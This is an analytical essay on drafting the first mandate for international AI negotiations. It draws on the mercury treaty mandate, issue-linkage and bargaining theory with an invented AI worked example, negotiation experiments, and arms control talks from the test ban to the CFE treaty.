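# Designing the first mandate for international AI negotiations: scope, precision and participation

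## What does a negotiating mandate decide?

A negotiating mandate is the agreed decision that opens a negotiation and sets its subject, intended result, participants, decision rule and deadline. Governments have written mandates for talks on arms control, climate change and pollution, and some are now writing them for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The parties must agree on the mandate before they discuss any rules, although they have different interests and face different oversight at home. Their choices can affect whether they reach an agreement and how valuable it is.

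All parties to a negotiation share one mandate, while each delegation has its own instructions, often private, on what its government or company authorises it to accept. The talks that produced the 2013 treaty on mercury pollution had both. In February 2009 the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a body of 58 elected governments, adopted the mandate. In December 2010, half a year after the first negotiating session, the Council of the European Union authorised the European Commission to negotiate on matters within the Union's competence, gave it negotiating directives and had it consult a special committee of member states. Instructions also limit the mandate itself, because delegates have to agree on its wording. The *Summary report, 16–20 February 2009* (2009) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, described the mercury negotiators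 as "stretched to the limits of their briefs".

### The parts of a mandate

The subject clause sets the scope of the talks, meaning the issues, technologies and activities they may cover, and so determines which deals are available. Jeong, in *International Negotiation*, describes negotiation as a search for a mutually acceptable solution by parties with differing preferences over the feasible outcomes. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. If a coal-burning country would fit filters to its power stations but never close them, and its neighbours would settle for filters, the range includes filters but not closure. Adding a subject can widen the range through issue linkage, the negotiation of several issues as one package so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The same country might accept stricter limits if the talks also covered money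 for new equipment. But adding a subject can also shrink the range, if some government would rather walk out than concede anything on it.

Legal form means whether the result is to be a binding treaty or protocol, or a political declaration. Parties may also leave it open. A government that expects a binding text has reason to weigh each clause more carefully, partly because in many countries the legislature must approve such a text. Binding form does not guarantee depth, which is how far an agreement requires parties to change what they would otherwise do. For example, a ban on new mercury mines is deep for a country that planned to open one but changes nothing for a country without ore. Parties can also spread their obligations over several texts. A framework convention, such as the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions.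 A protocol, such as that convention's Heavy Metals Protocol, is a more specific treaty under a framework convention.

Participation covers who negotiates, who observes and who must consent to the result. An agreement with more participants covers more of the problem but also faces more objections. At the first session of the mercury negotiations, one delegate rejected the Heavy Metals Protocol as a model because it did not include developing countries or countries from all regions, according to UNEP's *Report of the intergovernmental negotiating committee to prepare a global legally binding instrument on mercury* (2010).

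The decision rule determines how much weight an objection carries. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participant objects. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, work this way, so one state can stop a proposal that all the others support. The mercury committee required delegates to make every effort to reach consensus, but as a last resort they could decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Under strict consensus, the talks can go no further than the most reluctant participant will accept. The possibility of a vote gives that participant more reason to compromise, though the others cannot make it join the treaty.

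A deadline lets the chair plan sessions backwards from it and makes delays visible. Finally, the mandate decides who, if anyone, may add issues later. A government that fears where the talks might lead will want the list of issues closed before it agrees to start, while one that expects the problem to change will want a way to reopen the list.

### Why states fight over wording before there are rules

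Prenegotiation is the stage at which parties decide whether to negotiate and about what. Saunders (1984), in *Pre-Negotiation Phase*, examined the steps that led to the Egypt–Israel peace treaty and the obstacles that blocked talks between Israelis and Palestinians. Parties to that wider conflict would not recognise one another or talk, let alone commit to a negotiated settlement, so much diplomacy was needed before anyone could make a proposal. According to an essay at E-International Relations that draws on his work, the parties must define the problem and build a commitment to negotiate about it. Rothman, whom the essay also quotes, adds that they jointly structure the "substance and process of future negotiations", and a mandate puts that structure in writing.

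Researchers disagree about whether prenegotiation is part of the negotiation. In a literature review, Pantev places Zartman among those who treat it as the opening phase, and Janice Gross Stein, editor of *Getting to the Table* (1989), among those who treat it as a separate process that structures the later negotiation. If a dispute over a mandate is the first round of bargaining over the rule, one would expect much the same winners in both. If it is a separate process, governments may accept a mandate for other reasons, perhaps to buy time or to look cooperative, and discover only later how much it commits them to.

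On either account, a government has good reason to fight early. If it opposes rules on a subject, it can keep the subject out of the mandate by winning one dispute over wording. Once the subject is included, the government must resist proposals at session after session. If the mandate excludes the subject, governments that want a rule have to persuade the others to reopen the mandate.

The evidence is mostly case studies, including studies of the Egyptian–Israeli talks and of the decision to negotiate North American free trade, which Tomlin examined in Stein's volume. These studies document what preparation involved, but they cannot show that different preparation would have led to a different treaty.

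### The mercury mandate of 2009

Mercury travels long distances through the atmosphere and damages the nervous system, especially in infants and unborn children. Governments asked for a scientific assessment in 2001 and adopted a negotiating mandate eight years later, leaving open for most of that time whether the outcome would be legally binding. In 2003 they asked for views on binding, non-binding or other measures (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *A Brief History of the International Negotiations on Mercury*). In 2007 they chose a "two-track" approach, which continued voluntary work and kept a treaty possible. In October 2008 a working group agreed to put one legally binding option and three voluntary ones before the Council (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 January 2013*, 2013). The Zero Mercury Working Group (2008), a coalition of campaign groups, quoted a draft mandate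 from that autumn that referred only to controls "via a suitable framework".

Three months later, in paragraph 25 of UNEP's *Decision 25/5* (2009), the governments agreed to the "elaboration of a legally binding instrument on mercury", which could contain voluntary approaches as well as binding ones. Paragraph 26 set up an intergovernmental negotiating committee to "prepare" the instrument, starting in 2010, with the goal of finishing before the Council's 2013 session. "Elaboration" and "prepare" are mild words, but the governments committed themselves by specifying a binding instrument. This is relevant to the 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons, which uses "elaborate" rather than "negotiate".

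Paragraph 27 lists nine kinds of provision that the committee was to include: the objectives of the instrument; mercury supply and storage; demand in products and processes; international trade; emissions to the air; waste and contaminated sites; awareness and scientific information; capacity-building with technical and financial assistance; and compliance. Most entries specify a direction of change, usually "reduce", but none specifies an amount or a date. Under paragraph 28, the committee also had to consider matters such as giving countries discretion in how they carry out some commitments, transition periods for particular sectors, and trade in essential products that have no mercury-free substitute. The last item is any other aspect the committee "may consider relevant to mercury control".

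Paragraph 31 opened participation in the committee to all UN member states, regional organisations such as the EU, and relevant intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations. The committee's rules later allowed non-governmental organisations to contribute as observers but gave them no negotiating role. The rules also set the decision rule, which decision 25/5 does not specify. A preparatory working group recommended the rules in October 2009, and the committee adopted them at its first session.

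Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded disputes over a few words at the 2009 meeting in Nairobi, each reflecting a clear interest. China, with India's support, wanted to put off any decision on a negotiating committee until 2013. Both gave way when the others moved the first session from 2009 to 2010. India also wanted the talks to cover only intentional mercury emissions, which would have excluded coal-fired power. Switzerland replied that emissions from coal were intentional, because everyone knew that burning it releases mercury. Down To Earth's *Global treaty to control neurotoxin* reports that China and Indonesia backed India's position. The delegates settled on "anthropogenic", which covers emissions from coal without calling them intentional.

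The remaining dispute was over whether other metals could be added later. The EU wanted to allow lead and cadmium, to avoid a separate treaty for each, but the United States and Japan were opposed. In paragraph 30 the Council recognised that it might supplement the mandate by further decisions. The negotiators could therefore add issues about mercury themselves, but only the Council could add another substance.

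The committee agreed the text of the Minamata Convention on 19 January 2013, a month before the Council met. The table compares the treaty with the mandate. Its article numbers come from summaries by SPREP (the Pacific islands' environment programme) and the Zero Mercury Working Group (2019).

| Subject | Decision 25/5 (2009) | Minamata Convention (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and trade | Required: reduce both | Article 3: no new mercury mines; existing ones may run for up to fifteen years after the treaty takes effect for the country |
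| Products and processes | Required: reduce demand | Articles 4–6: phase-out or phase-down |
| Air emissions | Required: reduce | Article 8: controls |
| Waste and contaminated sites | Required: address | Articles 11–12 |
| Finance | Required: specify arrangements | Article 13: an existing environmental fund and a new assistance programme |
| Compliance | Required: address | A committee on implementation and compliance |
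| Small-scale gold mining | Named only under interim work | Article 7: controls |
| Releases to land and water | Only a general reference to "releases" | Article 9: controls |
| Health | Risks to consider | Article 16: parties are "encouraged" to act |
| Lead and cadmium | Scientific review; later addition possible | Not covered |

The treaty covers everything in paragraph 27 and goes beyond it. The decision mentions gold mining by individuals and small firms only as a subject for pilot projects and awareness campaigns during the talks, but the treaty gives it a separate article. This was possible because paragraph 27 introduces its list with "including", which made the list a minimum, and paragraph 28 let the committee take up other aspects of mercury. The treaty's objective, in UNEP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013), also keeps the word "anthropogenic".

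Much of the hard bargaining remained when the final session opened. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Geneva that delegates had still not settled which uses of mercury the treaty would restrict, or whether to list the banned uses or ban everything and list the exceptions. They closed the talks with a package on the preamble, finance and compliance. The mandate had put finance and compliance on the same list four years earlier, and paragraph 27 acknowledged that poorer countries' ability to carry out some obligations depended on assistance. That made it easier to propose trading finance for compliance, though developing countries would surely have asked for money in any case.

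One case cannot separate the mandate's effects on the treaty from those of the political shift that produced the mandate. The Council's 2007 decision had already named emissions, waste, demand, supply, storage, contaminated sites and better knowledge as priorities, so governments agreed on most of the subject matter two years before they agreed to negotiate a treaty. A precise mandate may therefore only record existing agreement. The other strong explanation is a change of government in Washington. The United States had opposed a binding treaty for years but dropped its opposition at the Nairobi meeting, and Australia, Canada, Argentina and Mexico soon followed. NRDC, an American environmental group, credited the reversal with moving China and India too in *U.N. Reaches Landmark Agreement to Reduce Global Mercury Pollution* (2009), although by the Bulletin's account those two held out longer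 and won the later start. The mandate probably helped to organise the work, since the committee went through the paragraph 27 provisions one by one at its first session and the deadline shaped its calendar.

Signing a treaty also does not guarantee that behaviour will change. At their sixth conference, the parties to the Minamata Convention recognised that continuing mercury mining and illegal trade, in particular to supply small-scale gold miners, are a challenge to implementing Article 3. Part of the difficulty is verification, which is how parties check that others comply. The parties rely partly on national reports, which include smuggling only if a government detects it and chooses to report it.

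### Scope, precision and participation

Three of the choices in a mandate are worth studying separately, because negotiators can vary each without changing the others. The first is scope, which in the mercury case was narrow in covering a single element but broad in following it from the mine to the waste dump. The second is precision, or how exactly the mandate states its subject and the kind of result it seeks. The governments in Nairobi specified the legal form and the topics but left every number to the negotiators. The third is participation, which was close to universal, with a vote as a fallback if a single government objected. Another group of governments could have combined the same narrow subject with a voluntary declaration, or the same binding form with a dozen participants, and different deals would have been possible.

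## When does adding or dropping an issue help parties agree?

Adding an issue to a negotiation helps when it benefits a party that would otherwise lose from the deal, provided that whoever provides that benefit still gains overall. Dropping an issue helps when including it would leave one party with a loss that the rest of the package can't offset. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) explained issue linkage as a form of trade in which two governments can exchange concessions across issues much as two people exchange goods.

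Tollison and Willett acknowledged that most of the well-known linkages of the 1970s had a less friendly motive, which was to extend a country's bargaining power from one area into another. For example, Richard Nixon's administration got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, covered both motives by treating the list of issues as something negotiators choose. He argued that adding or removing an issue can create or destroy a bargaining range, and can also give one side a gain at the other's expense.

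### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating about frontier AI. They could agree to report serious AI incidents to each other. A would learn a lot from B's reports, but B fears they would expose its weaknesses. They could also share software for defending against cyberattacks, which would help B more because A already has better tools. A could also lift its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to B. The table gives invented values for each issue, with no deal valued at zero.

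| Issue or package | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sharing defensive tools | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Both of these together | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Chip exports | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| All three together | −2 | +5 | +3 |

B would reject incident reporting alone and A would reject tool-sharing alone, because each would lose 1. Linking the two issues gives each country a net gain of 2, which creates a bargaining range. If the parties then add chip exports, A's gain of 2 becomes a loss of 2, so A refuses and the bargaining range disappears, even though B would gain more than before.

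Chip exports do this damage only if A and B cannot remove them. If the countries may sign part of the package, they can agree on the other two issues and each country gains 2. But the mandate might forbid that, or B might refuse to sign without chips in the hope that A will give way. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call a requirement that agreements cover several issues a "tie-in" and model its effects on countries that could otherwise make separate agreements with different partners.

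A and B could also split the issue. If A lifted a quarter of its restrictions and the values changed in proportion, A would gain 1 overall and B would gain 2.75. Both would prefer that to no deal, but A would do better if chips had never been on the agenda. This is the one-sided gain that Sebenius described, and it gives A a reason to keep chips out of the mandate even when a deal that includes them is possible.

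Side payments, meaning money or other compensation from one party to another, would change the result. Suppose that a unit of payment is worth 1 to both countries. A could pay B between 1 and 3 for incident reporting, and B could pay A the same for tool-sharing. Both issues would then pass without being linked. B could also rescue the three-issue package by paying A more than 2 and less than 5. Even so, the countries would do better to drop chip exports, because A loses more from them than B gains. A would need a payment of at least 4 to be as well off as under the two-issue deal, but B would pay at most 3.

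*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for getting more countries to cooperate. Linkage is often easier to defend at home than transfers, because a legislature that would never vote to send money to a rival might accept an exchange of concessions with it.

The example assumes that A and B know the values in the table. Real negotiators have to guess what each issue is worth to the other side, and they have reason to mislead each other. Sebenius also warned that extra issues bring complexity, unforeseen connections and higher negotiating costs. If the parties can include or exclude each issue, three issues allow 8 combinations and ten allow 1,024. Delegates never examine every combination, but each extra issue may bring in another ministry and group of experts.

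### Why parties bargain harder over lasting terms

Even when a bargaining range exists, the parties may take years to settle on a deal within it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this problem in two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then repeatedly decide whether to comply with the chosen deal. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives way and accepts the deal it likes less.

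Each state weighs what it would lose by waiting against what it would gain from better terms, and it gains more the longer those terms last. Before discounting, an extra gain of 1 a year adds up to 2 over two years and 30 over thirty. A long future therefore encourages both states to hold out for better terms at the start, although it also discourages cheating, because a cheater would lose many years of cooperation.

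For states that do not settle immediately, Fearon derived this formula:

Expected delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − x + y))

Here x is what state 1 receives each year under the deal it prefers, and y is what it receives under the other deal. Under either deal, state 2 receives 1 minus state 1's amount. Without a deal, states 1 and 2 lose c₁ and c₂ each year. Both discount the future at rate r. If x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5 and r is 10%, the expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If r is 5% instead, the expected delay is two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%.

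The same formula helps show when dropping an issue would save time. Suppose the states drop their most divisive issue, so that x falls to 0.6 and y rises to 0.4. With a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay falls from a year to about ten weeks. But the divisive issue may also be what made agreement urgent. If dropping it cuts what each state loses by having no deal from 5 to 1, the expected delay is almost nine months. The best issues to drop are therefore those that divide the parties sharply and add little to their joint gain, like chip exports in the example above.

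Fearon extended the argument to cooperation that will end at a known time. States agree sooner, on average, when that period is shorter. He noted that governments usually agree quickly on joint intervention to steady a currency, whereas border disputes can last for decades. He also pointed to talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in which governments expected to be bound by the result and bargained hard over it. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, they did not make the key concessions until just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired.

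These comparisons fit the argument but do not test it. Fearon listed other causes of delay, including the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to build support at home. Negotiations over territory also differ from those over currency intervention in many ways besides how long a settlement lasts.

For AI, the argument implies that governments might agree sooner on a first deal that covers only a few activities or expires after, say, two years. That works only if they believe the terms will lapse. Fearon observed that repeated negotiation within one institution creates precedents and focal points (obvious solutions that later negotiators converge on). A government that expects a two-year rule to shape every later rule has reason to fight over it as if it were permanent. A short term also makes the deal harder to enforce, since a cheater has fewer years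 of cooperation to lose.

Quick agreement can also be a bad sign. Fearon expected states that cannot verify compliance to bargain with little effort, or to make vague commitments for political purposes, because they do not expect anyone to enforce the result. A narrow first deal is worth more if the parties can detect violations.

Fearon's result depends partly on his assumption that only two deals are possible. If the states can propose any compromise between those two deals, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether a longer future means a longer delay. In talks among many countries, a state that holds out also risks being left out of a deal among the others, which encourages it to settle sooner unless the others need its consent.

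### Evidence from alliances and trade talks

Researchers cannot use lists of signed treaties alone to tell whether linkage helps parties agree, because those lists leave out failed talks. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on failed negotiations over European military alliances and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used statistical matching to compare talks with a linkage offer to otherwise similar talks without one. In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he estimated that between 1860 and 1945 an offer to add economic matters raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, for example from 50% to 86%.

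This is a large effect, but matching accounts only for differences the researcher recorded. A government may be more willing to offer trade terms when it already expects the alliance talks to succeed. Offers of trade cooperation also had no positive effect in talks from 1815 to 1859, so their value must depend on circumstances. Trade terms may have become a more useful concession because Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860 and many European governments followed with their own.

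In a later book, *Arguing about Alliances*, Poast traced failed talks to incompatible war plans and attractive alternatives to an agreement. A trade offer cannot easily reconcile the plans of two armies that intend to fight in different places. If governments with compatible plans were also readier to offer trade, some of the 36 points may be due to the plans rather than the offers.

Linkage might also affect whether parties keep an agreement. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. An enemy is likely to invade such a state, which gives its allies good reason to abandon it. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than those in other alliances. Closer relations between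 the allies could explain both the trade provisions and the allies' loyalty.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture from 1970 to 1999. She found that governments opened their farm markets further when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods. Farmers opposed the imports, but the wider talks gave industrial exporters a reason to support a deal. In the worked example, A's gain of 3 and loss of 1 might also fall on different industries or ministries. A would then accept the package only if the winners outweighed the losers in domestic politics.

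### Experiments on taking issues together

After fixing the list of issues, the parties must still decide whether to settle them one at a time. Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, compared groups that took issues in sequence with groups that negotiated them as a package. The groups working in sequence were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements, and they did worst when they decided by majority vote.

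The worked example suggests why. If A and B settle incident reporting first, B must accept a loss of 1 and hope that A will make up for it when they negotiate defensive tools. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes the same danger in step-by-step exchanges, where the party that moves first has to trust the other not to exploit it. B could at least refuse later items until it was compensated if decisions required unanimity, but under majority rule in a larger group, the others could outvote B on every item.

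A year earlier, however, the same three researchers had found no support for their prediction that groups following explicit agendas would earn lower profits (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988, *Group negotiation*). The harm may come from closing each issue before opening the next. An agenda does not always require this, because negotiators can discuss issues in order and treat nothing as final until they have agreed on everything.

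### Experiments on a single common commitment

Negotiators can also keep the subject the same and reduce the number of terms they have to settle. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this on 500 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants in groups of four decided how much to invest in a shared project. In the main version, each unit invested returned 0.4 units to each of two members, 0.6 to another and 0.8 to the last. The group received a total of 2.2 units, but the investor always got back less than 1, so a selfish member would invest nothing.

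Before investing, members could join a negotiation. In some groups, each member made an individual promise. In others, all the negotiators had to agree on a list with a separate figure for each of them. In the rest, each negotiator proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to all the negotiators. The table shows average investment as a share of the best level for the group.

| What the group negotiated | Binding promises, unequal members | Non-binding promises, unequal members | Binding promises, identical members |
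|---|---|---|---|
| Individual promises | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A separate figure for each member | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% | 57% |

When members were unequal and promises were binding, groups that had to agree on a separate figure for each member did so only 43% of the time, because each negotiator wanted the others to pay more. When they did agree, their commitments averaged 87% of the best level, so most of the loss came from failing to agree. A common minimum avoids this problem because a negotiator who raises the lowest proposal also raises what the others must invest, and nobody has to commit to more than they proposed. When members were identical, equal shares were an obvious solution and separate figures worked as well as a common minimum.

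Every group in the experiment negotiated about the same project, so the experiment does not show that fewer issues are better. Every member also had an interest in a fairly high minimum. In another negotiation, a party that wanted no rule at all could join and propose zero, which would make the common minimum zero for everyone.

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea in a setting closer to diplomacy. They ran six student conferences with a total of 120 delegates. At each conference, two committees of ten countries each negotiated under different written instructions, which worked much like a mandate. One committee had to produce national targets for cutting emissions, and the other had to agree on a single carbon price.

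Emissions fell by an average of about 5% under the national targets and about 20% under the carbon price over the years 2030 to 2050. With only six pairs of committees, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.163), but the difference for 2050 alone was (p = 0.019, one-sided test). In the carbon-price committees, 93% of delegations supported the final resolution, compared with 80% in the national-target committees. Hofmann and her co-authors had expected support to be lower under the carbon price.

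The instructions for the carbon-price committees differed in other ways that might explain part of the result. Delegates were told that countries had already agreed to a uniform price, which settled a hard question in advance. The instructions also included a border tax to protect members from cheaper imports, which linked climate policy to trade. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia saw high carbon prices abroad, combined with this tax, as a threat to their fuel exports. They offered to support the resolution if the others kept the price low.

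Both committees had instructions to leave compensation for poorer countries to a later conference. Delegates from developing countries thought about it anyway, and the prospect of compensation influenced all the negotiations. Leaving an issue out of a mandate may therefore postpone the bargaining over it without stopping parties from taking it into account.

### What the studies imply for present negotiations

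These studies seem to disagree about whether simpler talks are better because they vary different things. Poast compared alliance talks with and without an extra issue, Mannix and colleagues changed whether groups could trade concessions across the issues they already had, and Schmidt and Ockenfels reduced the number of figures within one issue. All three results are compatible with a mandate that includes several issues, negotiates them together and seeks a simple common measure for each. The carbon-price committees came closest to testing that combination, because they had a single price and a link to trade.

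A uniform rule can increase the need to link issues. If every country must accept the same figure, a country with unusually high costs cannot bargain for a lower one, so it will need compensation on some other issue.

Student subjects can show how a procedure affects people with a given set of incentives, but they have no ministries or voters to answer to, and the participants in Munich earned about €20 each. They also changed groups after every round, whereas governments deal with the same counterparts for decades. Governments probably also find it hard to agree on a separate figure for each party, and this may well be harder for 190 of them than for four people. But the size of the effect could be quite different, and Schmidt and Ockenfels cautioned against assuming that the same change would increase cooperation outside the laboratory.

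The alliances Poast studied involved real governments with much at stake, and they combined security with commerce, as many AI talks do. But those governments were trying to become allies, so each had some reason to welcome the other's growing strength. The United States and China are rivals. As Fearon explains, a state may reject a deal that benefits it today if it fears that the other side will use its own gains to extract concessions later. Chip exports could raise this fear. A tariff cut that helped secure an alliance in 1900 is weak evidence that a concession on chips would help produce an agreement on AI.

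## What happened when arms control talks started narrow or broad?

In three well-known sets of arms control talks, governments reached a treaty only after they changed what the talks covered. They dropped underground explosions from the nuclear test ban, wrote a new mandate for talks on conventional forces in Europe, and took intermediate-range missiles out of a package that also covered space weapons. This roughly fits linkage theory, which holds that dropping a divisive issue can create a range of deals both sides would accept. But in two of the three cases, one side had offered much the same narrow deal years earlier and the other had refused it, so scope can't be the whole explanation.

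### The nuclear test talks, 1958–1963

On 31 October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva on an internationally controlled ban on all nuclear weapon tests. Western governments had earlier tied a test ban to other disarmament measures, but the Americans and British dropped that condition in early 1959. The talks were then narrow in that they did not cover the weapons themselves, but broad in that they covered test explosions of every size in every environment.

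The talks stalled over inspections. Other countries can detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting radioactive debris that spreads beyond the tester's borders, but the seismic waves from an underground test can look like those of a small earthquake. In August 1958 experts from both sides had recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, but new American data soon suggested that it would identify fewer underground explosions than the experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three. The two sides had also not agreed on how large an area each team could search.

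In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed getting around the problem by starting with a ban on atmospheric tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused because it would let testing continue underground. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and underwater, with no inspections, and the Soviet Union refused again. Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963. Negotiators in Moscow then agreed on a text in only ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Khrushchev had also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but he settled for a promise to discuss it.

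The narrow offer hardly changed between 1962 and 1963, so something else must have changed Khrushchev's mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, which made further tests easier to give up. The narrow scope was probably necessary, since the parties could not agree on inspections, but it had not been enough in 1959 or 1962.

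Underground testing continued for almost thirty years. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990. Another attempt at a comprehensive ban, from 1977 to 1980, failed. Governments completed one in 1996, but it will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, *Signed but Not Sealed*, 2026).

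The partial ban may have delayed a full one. Fallout in milk and in children's teeth had turned much of the public against testing, and this pressure eased once the tests moved underground. President Kennedy also promised his military chiefs and the Senate a vigorous underground testing programme in return for their support. But the chiefs would have fought a comprehensive ban even harder, and without the 1963 treaty, the most likely alternative for the next few years was more testing in the open air. The three original parties never resumed open-air testing. France and China, which stayed out of the treaty, continued it until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

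### Conventional forces in Europe, 1973–1990

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. According to *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR*, NATO and the Warsaw Pact sought to reduce their forces in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The area was narrow, but the parties had left the purpose of the reductions open. The Warsaw Pact had more troops there, and NATO wanted it to make the larger cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* describes how "vehement" Soviet objections forced Western delegates to drop the word "balanced" from the official title, although they kept using it among themselves.

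Both sides opened the MBFR talks for reasons that had little to do with troop numbers. NATO governments wanted to discourage the US Congress from bringing soldiers home unilaterally, and the Soviet Union wanted Western agreement to a conference on European security. Freedman, in *Mutual Balanced Force Reductions*, treats MBFR as evidence of what happens when governments begin arms control talks "for political purposes without a clear basis for agreement".

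By 1978 the two alliances had accepted a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each in the area. They still couldn't agree on how many troops the East had to remove, because soldiers are hard to count from outside and NATO's estimate of the Eastern forces was about 150,000 higher than the Warsaw Pact's own figure. Geography also made agreement harder, since Soviet units would withdraw a few hundred kilometres while American units would have to cross the Atlantic. In *MBFR*, Dean also blamed his own side, writing that NATO had made "a classic arms control mistake" by trying to solve its military problems through larger cuts on the other side.

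The parties closed the talks on 2 February 1989. *Lessons from Failure* suggests they will probably come to be seen as the "most resounding failure" of postwar arms control. In a written answer in Hansard (1989), the British government regretted that the talks had produced no agreement but described them as a first exploration of conventional arms control that had improved mutual understanding.

By then the same governments, with a few more, had written a mandate for replacement talks. According to a history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators from 16 NATO and 7 Warsaw Pact states began discussing guidelines for the new talks on 17 February 1987. They initialled the mandate almost 23 months later, on 10 January 1989. The talks on the treaty itself opened on 9 March 1989 and lasted 20 months, so the parties spent longer on the mandate than on the treaty.

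The mandate, published by the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), settled several questions that had troubled the MBFR talks. It aimed to eliminate "disparities prejudicial to stability and security", which in practice meant that the side with more would cut more. It also made removing the capability for surprise attack a priority. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals, so Soviet units could no longer escape the limits by moving a short way back across the Soviet border. The participants accepted on-site inspections "as a matter of right" and agreed in advance that the result would be binding and that they would take every decision by consensus.

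The mandate defined the weapons less exactly than the area. Its subject was "conventional armed forces", including armaments and equipment, based on land in Europe. It excluded nuclear weapons, naval forces and chemical weapons. To cover weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, it provided that no conventional equipment would be excluded for having other capabilities. But it did not name tanks or any other type of equipment. NATO's opening proposal left out aircraft and helicopters, and the alliance agreed to include them only in May 1989. The final treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

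The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* had called for a mandate much like this while the MBFR talks were still under way. It recommended replacing manpower as the unit of account, extending the area to all of Europe and setting realistic verification requirements. It also proposed adding battlefield nuclear and chemical weapons, which the governments left out. The new mandate covered a larger area than MBFR and stated its purpose more clearly, but it firmly limited the types of weapon included, so it was not simply broader or narrower.

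Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990, the month after East Germany ceased to exist. Its preamble describes the parties as "guided by" the mandate. How much of the talks' success was due to that mandate?

The rival explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* gives his foreign policy reforms as the principal reason the treaty was possible and notes that he overruled his General Staff during the talks. In December 1988, five weeks before the participants completed the mandate, he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops whether or not the West reciprocated. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in the autumn of 1989. By the following spring, Soviet troops were leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia, so the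 treaty required less change than seemed likely when the talks opened.

MBFR, however, offers some evidence that a new leader alone was not enough. The talks continued for almost four years under Gorbachev and still produced nothing, even though NATO offered in December 1985 to begin small reductions without first agreeing on the number of troops. This evidence is weak, because Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces was still developing in 1986, and by the next year both sides had turned their attention to the new talks.

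The mandate's effect is also hard to separate from that of Soviet policy, because the Soviet government made some of its most important concessions in the mandate itself, accepting unequal cuts and intrusive inspections before the treaty talks began. Gorbachev was very probably a larger cause of the treaty than the mandate was. The mandate may have helped mainly by speeding up the talks. During the twenty months in which Europe's alliances were breaking up, negotiators did not have to reopen the questions of what area the treaty would cover and whether to allow inspections. The Soviet Union dissolved thirteen months after the signing.

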